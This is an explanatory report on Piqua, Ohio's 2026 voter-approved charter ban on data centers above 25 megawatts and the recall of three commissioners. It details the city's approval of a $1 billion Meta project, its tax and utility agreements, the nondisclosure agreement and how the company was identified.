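# The Piqua, Ohio ballot ban on data centers above 25 megawatts

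## Piqua and what its voters decided

On 3 November 2026, voters in Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people in western Ohio, banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts of power and recalled three of their five city commissioners. The commission had approved a $1 billion data center while a nondisclosure agreement barred the city from naming the company behind it, Meta.

Ali's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026) reported just after midnight that voters had "overwhelmingly" chosen both the recall and the ban. The following afternoon, *ELECTION 2026* (2026), from the Dayton television station WHIO, described the measure as prohibiting "any data centers" in the city. That description is too broad, because the ban covers only data centers above 25 megawatts, and a bank or hospital can run its own computers on far less.

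The ban is an amendment to the city charter, which serves as Piqua's constitution. Only voters can change a charter amendment, whereas a later commission can repeal an ordinance (an ordinary city law) by its own vote.

The commissioners facing recall were James D. Vetter, William Frederick Walker Jr. and Frank DeBrosse, according to Mercer County Outlook's *Miami County to hold Special Election for Piqua Ballot Issues* (2026). DeBrosse was also vice mayor. The recall removed three of the commission's five members, a majority, in one day. A week before the election, Mobley (2026) traced the recall to the dispute that produced the ban, in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*. The project's main opponent was Save Piqua, a residents' group. WHIO covered the group's plans to sue in *Community group planning to take legal action over Piqua data center plans* (2026).

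### The city, its government and its utilities

Piqua lies in Miami County, on the Great Miami River and Interstate 75, 27 miles north of Dayton. The 2020 census counted 20,354 residents in 8,494 households. The population has hardly changed since 1970, when it was 20,741. Piqua once produced linseed oil and underwear, and manufacturing is still important there. In 2018 the largest employer was Evenflo, which makes children's car seats and had 606 workers in the city. Hartzell Propeller, which makes aircraft propellers, had 313.

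Farmland begins at the city's edge, and some of it now lies inside the city limits. The City of Piqua's November 2025 presentation, *Piqua I-75 Exit 78 Business and Industrial Park*, describes how the land near one interstate exit had changed. A 2007 city plan marked the area for growth. The Statler Farms land went to auction in 2020, and developers followed. By late 2025 the city was planning a 1,168-acre industrial park there, all zoned for heavy industry. The park would cover roughly 15 percent of the land in a city of under twelve square miles. The data center campus alone would take up 607 acres.

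Piqua has had a commission and a city manager since 1930, according to American Municipal Power's *Piqua, Ohio* (2013). The elected commission sets policy, passes ordinances, approves the budget and hires the manager, who runs the city's departments from day to day. A majority of commissioners can dismiss the manager. Commission candidates run without a party label. Each of the five commissioners represents one ward, but voters from the whole city elect all five, so every Piqua voter could vote on all three recalls.

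The city also owns its electric, water and wastewater utilities. According to the City of Piqua's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each is funded by its own customers, and the money stays in a separate fund. Piqua has sold its own electricity since the 1930s, and from 1963 to 1966 it operated a small nuclear plant, the first city-run one in the country. Today the electric utility, Piqua Power System, runs two gas-fired generators but spends about 80 percent of its budget buying power. It belongs to American Municipal Power, a nonprofit wholesale supplier that had 134 member communities at the time of a Miami Valley Today report. Many of Piqua's neighbors instead buy from AES Ohio, a private utility formerly called Dayton Power & Light.

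The data center would have been an exception to this arrangement. Its site lies in Piqua Power System's territory, but the city planned to supply electricity only during construction. AES Ohio would take over once the computers were running, because it had the resources for so large a load. Rob Beeler of AES Ohio told residents that the agreement would let the company supply "this customer only", WHIO reported in July 2026. The city would still provide water and sewer service. Although the data center and Piqua's households would have different electric utilities, both would depend on the same regional grid.

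Electric bills were already a contentious issue. In 2026 the city proposed its first change in electric rates since 2015. A home using 750 kilowatt-hours a month, the city's figure for average use, would pay about $7 more a month in 2026, with smaller increases in each of the next three years. The city denied any link between the new rates and the data center. Its consultants, Sawvel & Associates, had left the project's costs and revenues out of their projections. The city also proposed lowering the monthly base charges for water and sewer service.

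### What a megawatt measures

A megawatt is a unit for the rate of electricity use, much as gallons per minute measure the flow of water. It equals one million watts, or a thousand kilowatts. The total electricity a customer uses over time is energy, measured in megawatt-hours. A data center running steadily at 25 megawatts uses 25 megawatt-hours every hour and about 18,000 in a month. Utilities report peak demand in megawatts and energy in megawatt-hours on the U.S. Department of Energy's *Form EIA-861 Annual Electric Power Industry Report*.

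People still confuse power with energy. A group of Ohio residents proposed a statewide ban with the same 25-megawatt threshold, and WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) gave it as 25 megawatts "a month". If that means an amount of electricity, the unit is wrong, because a megawatt measures the rate at which electricity is used.

Peak load is the highest rate at which a site draws power at any moment, and it can differ a good deal from what yearly use would suggest. Piqua Power System's review of 2020 has figures for two local factories:

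| Customer | Energy used in the year | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic Recycling Tech | 14.3 million kilowatt-hours | 2.6 megawatts |
| Jackson Tube | 8.4 million kilowatt-hours | 3.9 megawatts |

(The review labels the peaks as kilowatt-hours, evidently a mistake for kilowatts.) Jackson Tube used far less electricity over the year than the plastics recycler but had a higher peak, so a limit on peak load would restrict it more than the recycler, while a limit on yearly use would do the opposite. The two companies were the utility's largest customers by revenue, and both peaked far below 25 megawatts.

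A home that uses 750 kilowatt-hours a month draws about one kilowatt on average. At that rate, all of Piqua's households together would average about 9 megawatts, though their peak on a hot afternoon would be higher. A site running at 25 megawatts draws nearly three times that average. A hyperscale data center, the very large kind that the biggest technology companies commission, usually draws 100 megawatts or more. The city's November 2025 presentation gave the Piqua project's acreage, floor space, cost and number of jobs, but no figure in megawatts.

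### Initiative, referendum and recall

Ohio voters can overrule the people they elect in several ways, each of which begins with a petition. An initiative puts a new law or a charter amendment to the voters. A referendum lets them decide on a law that a governing body has already passed. A recall is a vote to remove an elected official before the term ends. Piqua's *Charter* has separate provisions for all three. For instance, an ordinance that residents propose by initiative goes first to the commission, which can pass it without an election.

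Residents can use a referendum to challenge a decision they dislike, but a governing body can make this harder by passing the measure as emergency legislation. Such legislation takes effect at once, and Ohio governments often treat it as closed to referendum. Piqua's charter has a section on referendums on emergency ordinances, so this practice may not fully apply there.

In November, Piqua voted on a charter amendment and three recalls. Voters did not decide whether to keep or repeal the data center agreements that the commission had already approved, and a rule about what companies may build is different from canceling a contract.

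### Why companies were looking at western Ohio

A large data center needs a great deal of electricity in one place, water for cooling, and enough open land for its buildings and any later expansion. Western Ohio has flat farmland near highways and high-voltage lines. At the Piqua site, a 69-kilovolt transmission line already crossed the land, and a 138-kilovolt substation stood nearby. According to the city, water and wastewater capacity were each four million gallons a day.

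Amazon weighed similar factors when it picked a 471-acre site in Wilmington, southeast of Dayton. According to Choose Clinton County's *Data Center FAQs*, the company chose the site because the city's wastewater treatment plant was close by, which made the necessary water and sewer works affordable. Amazon is also building in Sidney, the next city north of Piqua on Interstate 75. The City of Sidney's *Proposed Data Center FAQ* describes that project as a center for cloud computing, meaning computing that businesses and governments rent over the internet. But in Urbana, east of Piqua, the city council paused a data center project in March 2026.

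Taxes were the other attraction. Grow Piqua Now's *City of Piqua*, a pitch to businesses, advertised lower taxes along with affordable land and the interstate. The city offered the data center a 15-year exemption from property tax on the added value of the buildings, with agreed payments to the city and the schools in place of the tax. Ohio also grants data centers tax exemptions through the Ohio Tax Credit Authority.

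In late May 2026, Governor Mike DeWine told the authority to stop considering new requests for those exemptions while a joint legislative committee studied the growth of data centers. WHIO reported that the governor's office stressed this was not a ban. Companies could still build and seek property-tax relief from a city. The pause therefore did little for opponents in Piqua, where the commission had already approved the project and the incentives the city listed were local. Piqua's presentation does not mention a state exemption, and it is not publicly established whether Meta sought one for this site.

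### Timeline

- 2024: Annexations and zoning changes prepared the land near exit 78, and a prospective user showed interest.
- 3 November 2025: The city presented the $1 billion data center without naming the company.
- April 2026: About two dozen people protested during a commission meeting, WHIO reported.
- Late May 2026: Governor DeWine paused new state tax exemptions for data centers.
- Early June 2026: About three dozen people protested outside city hall; Save Piqua had hired a lawyer and planned to sue.
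- July 2026: AES Ohio described its plan to supply the data center.
- August 2026: The city named Meta, which pledged $8 million for emergency equipment, WHIO reported.
- 26 September 2026: The city's notice of a special recall election appeared in the local press.
- 3 November 2026: Voters banned data centers above 25 megawatts and recalled three commissioners.

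## How the city approved the data center

Piqua approved the data center in stages between May 2024 and August 2026. The city first allowed data centers on industrial land. It then annexed and zoned the site and agreed on taxes and utilities with J5 LLC, a company later shown to be tied to Meta. It also let a private electric utility build inside the city limits.

### Data centers enter the zoning code

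Plans for the land near exit 78 predate the data center. Around the time of the Statler Farms auction in 2020, the commission approved a development agreement for more than 660 acres there, recently annexed from neighboring Washington Township. Dayton Daily News' *Piqua city officials approve development deal for large land annexation* described $200 million worth of possible warehouses, offices and factories, along with a quarry that opponents were fighting in court. The article doesn't mention a data center, but the incentives under discussion included both tax arrangements that the data center later received.

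Zoning divides a city's land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Piqua added data centers to its list through Ordinance O-5-24, which appears in the City of Piqua's *Piqua City Commission Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 16 April. The ordinance made data centers a "special" use in light industrial districts, where each one needs its own permit. It made them a "permitted" use in heavy industrial districts, so a builder who meets the code's standards there does not need a separate decision on whether a data center belongs.

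The ordinance's definition of a data center covers buildings designed or modified to house networked computers, together with their power and cooling equipment. It applies whether the operator sells computing to other companies or runs the building for a single user. The only standards specific to data centers are for screening outdoor areas where tractor-trailers load and park. The ordinance set no limit on a data center's size, electricity use, water use or noise.

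Most of O-5-24 dealt with matters other than data centers, such as historic preservation reviews and a $30 fee for zoning letters. The Planning Commission, a five-member board that advises on land use, held a public hearing and recommended the changes 5–0 on 10 April. The final reading was on 21 May. The City of Piqua's *Piqua City Commission Meeting Agenda* (2024) for that night lists the ordinance as "An ordinance to amend Title XV: Land Usage", so a resident who read only the agenda would not have learned that it concerned data centers. The city commission passed it 4–0, with Mayor Kris Lee and commissioners James Vetter, Frank DeBrosse and Thomas Hohman in favor and Paul Simmons absent. Nobody from the public spoke about the data center clause that night, and the commissioners did not discuss it.

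The timing suggests that staff may have written the clause with this project in mind, but the staff report on O-5-24 gives no reason for adding data centers. The city's own chronology dates the first interest from a developer to 2023 and from a prospective user to 2024. By March 2024 the city had hired a law firm, Bricker Graydon, to advise on one of the tax exemptions it later used.

### Annexation and heavy-industrial zoning

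Part of the site still lay outside Piqua. On 19 September 2024, the Miami County commissioners authorized the annexation of more than 329 acres from Washington Township under a 2006 agreement between the city and township. Matthew McQuade, a consultant for the applicant, said that planning was still in "a relatively early phase" and that the land would need water and sewer lines (Baird, 2024, *MC Commissioners OK annexation to Piqua*). Paul Oberdorfer, the city manager at the time, promised more details the next month. Also in 2024, the city commission authorized a $1,985,000 contract with the engineering firm Fishbeck for the first phase of a master plan for the area around exit 78.

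The city commission accepted the annexation in 2025 through Resolution R-8-25. Later that year it annexed two smaller pieces of 31.5 and 1.5 acres and zoned four parcels of the site as heavy industrial. The three annexations total about 363 acres, so at least 244 of the project's 607 acres must have joined the city some other way. Annexation put the land under Piqua's zoning code, and the 2024 ordinance made data centers a permitted use on land zoned heavy industrial.

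### The project on the table

According to the presentation of 3 November 2025, the company planned to build a campus with two data center buildings of 350,000 square feet each, in overlapping construction phases lasting three to five years. WHIO-TV compared each building to six football fields. If both are single-story, they would cover less than 3 percent of the site.

The company would invest $1 billion in fixed assets, which can include equipment as well as buildings, and another $78 million in infrastructure. More than 1,000 people would work on the site at the peak of construction. Afterward the campus would have 50 full-time jobs paying over $100,000 a year.

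### The votes of 3 November 2025

Before the commission acted, the boards of Piqua City Schools and the Upper Valley Career Center, the area's vocational school district, each approved an agreement on tax increment financing (TIF). The city needed their consent because a TIF redirects tax revenue that school districts would otherwise receive.

City staff presented the project on 3 November, and the commission voted on it at the same meeting. Ordinance O-18-25 set up the TIF. Resolution R-114-25 authorized the city to sign agreements with J5. Two other resolutions changed the city's contracts with its lawyers, Bricker Graydon, and with Encompass Engineering. Each measure passed 4–0, with Lee, Vetter, DeBrosse and Hohman in favor and Simmons absent.

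The commission passed O-18-25 as emergency legislation, whereas the 2024 zoning ordinance had no emergency clause and went through three readings over five weeks.

R-114-25 covered "one or more data centers" on or adjacent to the site, along with accessory uses and utility buildings, so its wording allowed for more than the two buildings the public had just seen in the presentation.

Voters recalled three commissioners a year later. Two of them, Vetter and DeBrosse, had voted for these measures, but the third, William Walker, was not yet on the commission at the time.

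The city and J5 signed the development agreement and the water and wastewater agreement on the same day in 2026. The first set the company's yearly payments to the city, and the second covered the water and sewer works. The developer also filed plans with the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency to clear trees from the site.

### How the tax arrangement works

The city applied two Ohio incentives to the same buildings. One is the Community Reinvestment Area (CRA), a zone where a city can exempt new construction and renovation from property tax. Piqua granted a 100 percent exemption for 15 years. Trenton, another Ohio city, agreed to exempt a data center developer from 75 percent of the tax on each new building for the same period, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026).

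Piqua could remove the building tax for the first 15 years without asking the school boards because its zone dates from 1992, two years before Ohio tightened the rules. That explanation comes from *What is a CRA and TIF?*, an unsigned guide to the project that quotes the agreements at length. The boards did have a say over the TIF.

A TIF also exempts new value from property tax, but the owner must make payments equal to the tax. The money goes into a city fund for public works instead of to the usual recipients. The legal steps are standard in Ohio. For example, a City of Lancaster ordinance cites the same part of state law to declare new value a "public purpose", exempt it and require payments in place of the tax.

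Piqua's TIF lasts 30 years and covers all of the added value. State law gives the CRA priority, so the arrangement has two halves:

- In years 1 to 15, the buildings are exempt, and the owner makes no TIF payments on them.
- In years 16 to 30, the owner pays the equivalent of the full property tax on the buildings. The county treasurer collects it for the city's TIF fund. Up to half can reimburse the company for public works that it financed, and up to half can pay for the city's own infrastructure.

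The CRA exempts only buildings, so a different rule applies to the land. According to the City of Piqua, the schools, the city and other public bodies keep all the tax they already receive from the property, and the schools also receive an amount equal to the tax on any rise in the land's value.

The payments to the schools for the buildings are less clear. In O-18-25, the city says it intends to pay the schools the taxes they would have received "but for" that ordinance. The ordinance created the TIF, not the CRA, so this commitment, read literally, does not cover the building taxes that the CRA removes in years 1 to 15. The city's presentation lists a separate payment to the schools for each building during those years but gives no amount.

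### The payments to the city

The development agreement also requires the company to make a payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, to the city's general fund. In tax years 1 to 5, it owes $735,000 a year for each building that meets a condition called the "PILOT Building Trigger". With two qualifying buildings, that is $1.47 million a year, or $7.35 million over five years.

In years 6 to 20, the company must pay the greater of $735,000 per building or $1.47 million in total each year, with an inflation adjustment capped at 3 percent. Two buildings would bring the city at least $29.4 million over 20 years before inflation. If the adjustment reached 3 percent every year from year 6 and compounded, the total would be about $35.5 million. From year 6, the company also owes $1.80 per square foot for any building larger than 350,000 square feet. After year 20, the annual payment returns to $735,000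 per building.

The guaranteed minimum of $1.47 million a year starts only in year 6. If only one building qualified during the first five years, the city would receive $3.7 million in that period instead of $7.35 million, and the 20-year total before inflation would fall to about $25.7 million.

The city's presentation does not give the buildings' taxable value or the local tax rate, and both are needed to compare the PILOT with ordinary property tax. It does not divide the $1 billion between buildings and equipment, and the county auditor cannot value the buildings before they are built. Ohio taxes real estate on 35 percent of its market value and states rates in mills, each worth $1 per $1,000 of that reduced value. The table shows the rate at which ordinary tax on the buildings would equal the PILOT, for four assumed building values.

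| Assumed market value of both buildings | Value subject to tax (35 percent) | Rate that would raise $1.47 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $35 million | 42 mills |
| $300 million | $105 million | 14 mills |
| $500 million | $175 million | 8.4 mills |
| $1 billion | $350 million | 4.2 mills |

If the buildings were worth $300 million and the combined local rate were 50 mills, ordinary tax would come to $5.25 million a year, more than three times the PILOT. The value and rate are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not Piqua's figures. The city would share that tax with the schools, the county and other bodies, whereas the whole PILOT goes to the city's general fund. The city government could therefore gain from the exchange even if the public bodies as a group collected less.

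The last row of the table is probably far too high, because much of the cost of a data center is for computers. Ohio phased out its property tax on general business equipment between 2005 and 2009, so the servers would owe no property tax with or without Piqua's exemption. Companies do pay sales tax when they buy servers, unless the state grants an exemption. The Ohio Tax Credit Authority's *Meeting Minutes 10.27.2025* (2025) record a partial exemption for EdgeConneX, a data center operator in New Albany, near Columbus. The state waived half the sales and use tax on the company's equipment for ten years in return for a $1 billion investment and 32 jobs.

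### Water, sewers and the $75 million account

The company estimated that the campus could use up to two million gallons of water a day and would return half of it to the local system, according to documents that WHIO-TV reviewed in late 2025. The two-million-gallon maximum is half of the industrial park's advertised water capacity. The city said it would meet the campus's peak demand, at the rates other large customers pay, and still have spare capacity.

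Serving the park requires larger pipes. The city planned to extend water mains of 16 and 20 inches and sewer mains of 12 and 20 inches, and it proposed a new water tower. To pay for the public works that the project needs, the water and wastewater agreement uses an escrow account, which holds money for a stated purpose under the control of both parties. Within 90 days of signing, the parties must open the account, and the company must deposit the estimated cost of design and construction, up to $75 million. The city then pays its contractors from the account and does not have to borrow. (The city's figure for the company's infrastructure investment was slightly higher, $78 million, and the presentation does not explain the difference.)

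This protects the city if the works cost money and the data center never opens. The city said the project "pays for infrastructure improvements", but the TIF agreement lets the company recover its certified costs, starting in year 16, from the payments it makes in place of property tax. How much it would recover depends on the value of the buildings. Under the earlier assumptions of $300 million in buildings and a 50-mill tax rate, half of the TIF payments would total about $39 million over 15 years, so the company would recover only part of a $75 million deposit.

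### How much electricity the campus would need

A filing with the regional grid operator probably contains the megawatt figure missing from the city's presentation. PJM coordinates the high-voltage grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states. PJM's *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2026), dated 8 May, describes a request to AES Ohio from a data center customer near the Eldean Substation in Piqua. The customer wanted its supply to grow in seven steps:

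| Date | Total new load requested |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | 45 megawatts |
| December 2028 | 205 megawatts |
| May 2029 | 365 megawatts |
| December 2029 | 600 megawatts |
| May 2030 | 870 megawatts |
| November 2031 | 1,140 megawatts |
| May 2033 | 1,400 megawatts |

The request had grown since AES Ohio first presented it in July 2025, four months before the commission's vote. The February version of PJM's *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2026) lists the new schedule alongside what appears to be the original, which stopped at 600 megawatts in December 2030.

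The filing does not name the customer. The location, the utility and the kind of business all match the Meta project, and no other data center of this size is publicly known in Piqua. But 1,400 megawatts is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 square feet the city described, because it would mean 2,000 watts per square foot, an extremely high density. If the customer is Meta, it may have been planning more buildings, which R-114-25 would allow and the site has ample room for. The first step alone, 45 megawatts, is well above the 25-megawatt limit that voters later adopted.

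Supplying that load would take $591.5 million of grid work in four phases, ending in June 2032. AES Ohio would build two substations, Concord and Brown, and several lines, including one of about 37 miles to a substation that another utility plans to build. The filing lists the customer as paying only $23.2 million of this, for the lines from the Concord substation to the site, and does not state who would pay the rest. AES Ohio told WHIO that its contracts make large customers "bear the cost for any new transmission required", and that it files those contracts with the federal energy regulator. A contract with this customer would settle who pays the rest, but the May filing still listed the grid work as "conceptual".

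### The agreement with AES Ohio

Piqua Power System was not equipped to serve a customer this large. The data center's first 45 megawatts alone would be more than ten times the 2020 peak demand of either of the utility's two largest customers by revenue. According to the City of Piqua, the data center would pay all the costs of the power the utility supplied for construction.

AES Ohio needed a franchise, the commission's permission to build, to serve a site in the city utility's territory. The November 2025 presentation had left the power agreement for a "future date", and the agreement came before the commission in the summer of 2026 as Ordinance O-7-26. This Local Life's *Piqua City Commission to Hold Public Hearing on AES Ohio Franchise Ordinance* (2026) carried the city's notice of a hearing on 11 August. The ordinance would let AES Ohio "construct, maintain and operate electric utility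 facilities within the city". In July, AES Ohio had described a limit to one customer, which the notice did not mention. At a commission meeting that month, dozens of residents asked for the franchise to be rejected, many of them worried about their electric bills.

Shortly before the commission voted, the city announced that Meta had pledged $8 million for emergency equipment and staff. The city's statement, published by This Local Life as *Meta Pledges $8 Million to Piqua for Emergency Services Equipment, Personnel*, still called the data center a "proposal" and described what would happen "if the project is approved". The city had already zoned the land and signed the development and water agreements, and it did not specify which approval was missing. According to the statement, Meta would invest $1 billion in the Piqua project, and Piqua would also share in a separate $1 billion national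 fund for all the American communities where Meta owns and operates data centers. WHIO treated the two sums as one.

The commission approved the AES Ohio agreement that August. DeBrosse argued for it, saying the city had long waited for "someone to take a chance on us". WHIO-TV did not report the vote tally, so its report does not show how Walker voted. This was the only major data center decision known to have come after he joined the commission. Alisha Lange, the head of Save Piqua, said she would start the process of overturning the agreement.

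## The nondisclosure agreement and how Meta was identified

When the commission voted in November 2025, city officials could not tell residents who owned J5 LLC. They confirmed at the meeting that Piqua had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), according to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*.

An apparent copy of the NDA later turned up on Facebook. It bears the signature of Piqua's economic development director, a city employee, not an elected commissioner. Hunterbrook's article does not give the signing date, the agreement's duration or the penalty for breaking it. It also does not state whether the four commissioners who voted for the project knew who was behind it.

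Officials could still disclose many details of the project. The city's slides listed the acreage, floor space, investment, jobs and main tax terms, but called the investor only "company". City documents obtained by WHIO-TV named J5 LLC, which also did business as Shaytura LLC, and included the company's estimate of daily water use. The project was code-named Project Klondike.

Piqua's residents had a water estimate but not the company's name, whereas in other places the missing information was water use. When WHIO-TV requested an agreement between Google and Douglas County, Georgia, the copy it received had every reference to water use blacked out. In Sidney, city documents named Amazon as the investor, but WHIO-TV could not find out how much water Amazon expected to use.

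The city told WHIO-TV that the company expected to reveal its identity sometime in 2026, but the commission did not wait for the company to do so.

### Tracing J5 to Meta

Hunterbrook Media, an investigative news outlet, identified Meta in April 2026. Its investment affiliate, Hunterbrook Capital, could profit when an article moves a share price. Hunterbrook disclosed that the affiliate held no positions related to the Piqua article at publication, but said this could change at any time. This arrangement is a reason to check the outlet's claims, and the main evidence here was a state record that anyone could look up.

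J5 is registered in Delaware, which does not require a limited liability company (LLC) to name its owners in public filings. A company that does business in other states must usually register there too. WHIO-TV had found J5's Ohio registration, from the summer of 2025, but did not report an owner from it. Nevada, however, requires LLCs registered there to file a yearly list of their managers.

J5's Nevada filing gave its address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, which is in Meta's headquarters compound. It listed David Kling as J5's manager. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had listed Kling as a vice president, deputy general counsel and corporate secretary in a 2021 filing with the federal securities regulator.

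The information in J5's filing was the strongest evidence in the investigation. J5 had supplied it itself, and an unconnected company would have had little reason to give Meta's address and put a senior Facebook lawyer in charge. The 2021 document cannot show that Kling still worked for Meta when J5 made the filing, but the address points to Meta even if he had left.

Hunterbrook then looked at Pamela Gregorski, who had signed J5's registrations in both Ohio and Nevada. Gregorski is a senior manager at Corporation Service Company, a Delaware firm that handles corporate paperwork for other businesses. OpenCorporates, a database of company records, listed Gregorski as an officer of 78 companies. Hunterbrook linked six of them to data centers:

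| Company | State | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Orla LLC | Indiana | Meta, confirmed |
| Laidley LLC | Louisiana | Meta, confirmed |
| Pelican Leap LLC | Louisiana | Meta, confirmed |
| Wurldwide LLC | Texas | Meta, confirmed |
| Hatchbo LLC | Arkansas | Not confirmed |
| J5 LLC | Ohio and Nevada | Not confirmed in April 2026 |

Every data center company on the list with a known owner belonged to Meta. That made Meta a likely owner of J5, but the evidence was circumstantial, since someone in Gregorski's line of work can sign for many unrelated clients. Hunterbrook could not confirm, for example, that Hatchbo was affiliated with Meta. Hatchbo had agreed to rent 500 megawatts of power equipment for ten years, and a securities filing described it as an affiliate of a global technology company.

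The last link came from Mount Orab, a village in southern Ohio where DB Stu LLC was proposing a data center. A local television station had published the NDA that DB Stu used there, which a village council member had signed. Hunterbrook found it almost identical to the NDA posted on Facebook with J5's name on it.

Similar wording is weak evidence of a common owner, because lawyers reuse contract templates and different companies can hire the same lawyers. No one had confirmed who owned DB Stu, but Hunterbrook had separate reasons to suspect Meta. Gregorski had incorporated DB Stu on the same day as Balloonist LLC, a confirmed Meta subsidiary in Wisconsin, and DB Stu's Ohio filings listed a Delaware company that also appeared in the paperwork of Laidley and Pelican Leap. The matching NDAs were therefore better evidence of a link between DB Stu and J5 than of who owned J5, which the Nevada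 filing had already shown.

Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment, and the Piqua city manager's office did not comment before publication. In July, three months after the article, WHIO reported that the NDA still prevented the city from naming the company.

### The city names Meta

In August 2026, nine months after the commission approved the agreements with J5, the city named Meta in a press release about the $8 million pledge. WHIO-TV described this as the city's first public acknowledgment of the company behind the project. Richie Kurtzman, an economic development director at Meta, had outlined the pledge in a letter to the commissioners.

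The release, as This Local Life published it, does not mention J5. But WHIO-TV reported that Meta's project was on the land off Washington and Farrington roads, the site covered by J5's agreements, so the announcement supported Hunterbrook's main finding. It did not establish who owned DB Stu or Hatchbo.

By then Save Piqua had submitted its petitions for a ban and for the recalls, and the commission had only one known major vote left on the project, on the AES Ohio agreement.

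### The dispute over secrecy

Agreements like Piqua's are common. The researcher Eric Bonds found them in 25 of 31 cases in Virginia, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reported that companies ask landowners as well as public officials to sign them.

One argument for nondisclosure agreements is that a landowner who learns that one of the world's richest companies wants a field can hold out for far more than its value as farmland. Adam Weaver, a real estate partner at the law firm Pillsbury, said in an interview summarized by the firm (2026) that confidentiality helps developers and landowners keep a competitive advantage while they negotiate. In WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026), Marcos Nichols, the city manager of Trenton, Ohio,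 also pointed to competition for land.

Another argument for nondisclosure agreements is that they keep a company's plans from its competitors. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told WHIO-TV that data center companies, like those in any industry, have to protect "proprietary and competitive information". Competitors can learn from a company's choice of site where it plans to expand and how soon.

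Both arguments are strongest before a company has secured its land and settled its plans. In Piqua, much of that work was done by the time of the vote. Chris Schmiesing, the city's economic development director in late 2025, described the site that month as a "tract of land assembled for development". Meta may still have wanted to hide its plans from competitors, but the risk that farmers would raise their prices had probably shrunk.

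Choose Clinton County, which promotes development around Wilmington, makes a more limited case for NDAs, arguing that they only delay disclosure until a company is ready to proceed. It says the details then come out in public meetings and formal approvals, and that the public can still oversee incentives, zoning and infrastructure. Piqua's approvals took place in public and contained many details, but the owner's name came out long after those votes.

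Soon after the vote, Alisha Lange of Save Piqua objected to the secrecy. "Why is it such a secret?" she asked WHIO-TV, arguing that residents should know who wanted to build in their community. Even if the yearly payments and water terms are the same whoever owns J5, the owner's finances matter to anyone judging whether J5 can keep a 20-year promise, because a company set up for one project may own little else.

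If residents had known in November 2025 that the company was Meta, they could have asked about its record in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin. Wisconsin Watch found that Meta used two shell companies there to develop a $1 billion data center, and that local officials kept the project hidden for more than a year. Residents could also have pressed the commission to ask such a wealthy company for more before giving its approval. City staff could bargain in private, but voters could not judge how well they had done without knowing which company they had bargained with. The consumer group Public Citizen complains more broadly that NDAs shut people out of decisions that directly affect their communities.

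Some critics of NDAs want more development. According to Scioto County Daily News' *Ohio lawmakers move to ban NDAs for elected officials*, State Representative Brian Stewart, a Republican and former local official, said that secrecy "breeds distrust amongst taxpayers" and so harms economic development. Pillsbury's summary notes that many in the industry are reconsidering NDAs, and that experts warn a public backlash could endanger projects. Piqua had such a backlash, but its residents also objected to the project's effects on water, electric bills and farmland. No survey has separated those concerns from anger about the NDA.

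The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents residential utility customers, accepts that protecting business information may be appropriate in some cases. But it advises officials to consult a lawyer before signing an NDA and to make sure that the agreement does not limit public participation.

### House Bill 695

Stewart and a fellow representative, Adam Bird, proposed banning many of these agreements. Bird, who represents residents of Mount Orab, introduced House Bill 695 after the NDA there became public. The bill would prohibit county commissioners, township trustees, village mayors and village council members from entering into NDAs, according to *H.B. 695 Bill Analysis* (Bethel, 2026).

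Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 695* is not specific to data centers. For county commissioners, it defines an NDA as a contract that stops a member from "disclosing, discussing, describing, or commenting on county matters" related to the member's duties. An official who broke the bill's ban on NDAs could face a civil fine of up to $1,000, which the state attorney general would enforce. Any NDA that an official signed, amended, extended or renewed after the law took effect would be void, according to Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 695, Fiscal Note*. Older agreements would stand until someone changed or renewed them.

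As introduced, the bill would not apply to Piqua. Ohio classifies municipalities of 5,000 or more people as cities, and the bill covers no city officials. Adding city commissioners to the bill would not be enough, because a staff member signed Piqua's NDA and the bill restricts only elected officials. The bill would cover cases like those in Mount Orab, where a village council member signed an NDA, and Scioto County, where the county commissioners signed NDAs while negotiating over a Google data center.

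Another proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 784*, is closer to Piqua's situation because it applies to NDAs with political subdivisions, which ordinarily include cities, and covers appointed as well as elected officials. But it would only prevent those agreements from covering water use and require data centers to report their consumption. The water estimate in Piqua was already public, and the bill would not have required anyone to name Meta.

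In June 2026, State Senator Brian Chavez unveiled a much larger data center bill that also covers NDAs. Ohio Capital Journal's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026) listed tax breaks, water use and utility billing among the bill's other subjects. Donaldson's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) reported that a last-minute attempt to pass data center rules before the summer recess failed on 10 June amid a dispute over the tax breaks.

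The House Local Government Committee heard from the two sponsors of House Bill 695 on 11 March 2026 and held a second hearing on 20 May, the last action listed in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 695*. If the bill has not passed when the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of December 2026, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

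## The arguments for and against the data center

People in Piqua still disagreed about the data center after learning that Meta was behind it. Opponents also expected it to strain the water supply, raise electric bills and take farmland out of use. Supporters wanted the investment, in a city whose population had hardly changed since 1970.

### Save Piqua

Alisha Lange, whose name WHIO-TV spelled "Lang" in August 2026, heads Save Piqua, the residents' group that led the campaign against the project. She has listed farmland among the things she wants to protect. WHIO (2026) described another resident, Cree St. Meyer, as one of the group's leaders. The group's founder and founding date are not publicly established.

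On 18 March 2026, someone who said they grew up in Piqua started an online petition, *Save Piqua! Stop the data center*. The author objected to the project's likely effects on water, noise and utility bills, asked planners to consider "less invasive solutions", and wrote that the signers were "not against progress". Hunterbrook Media counted more than 2,500 signatures in April. That equals about 12 percent of the city's population, but people living elsewhere could also sign, so the count does not show how many Piqua voters agreed. The petition had no legal force and was separate from the petitions that led to the November election.

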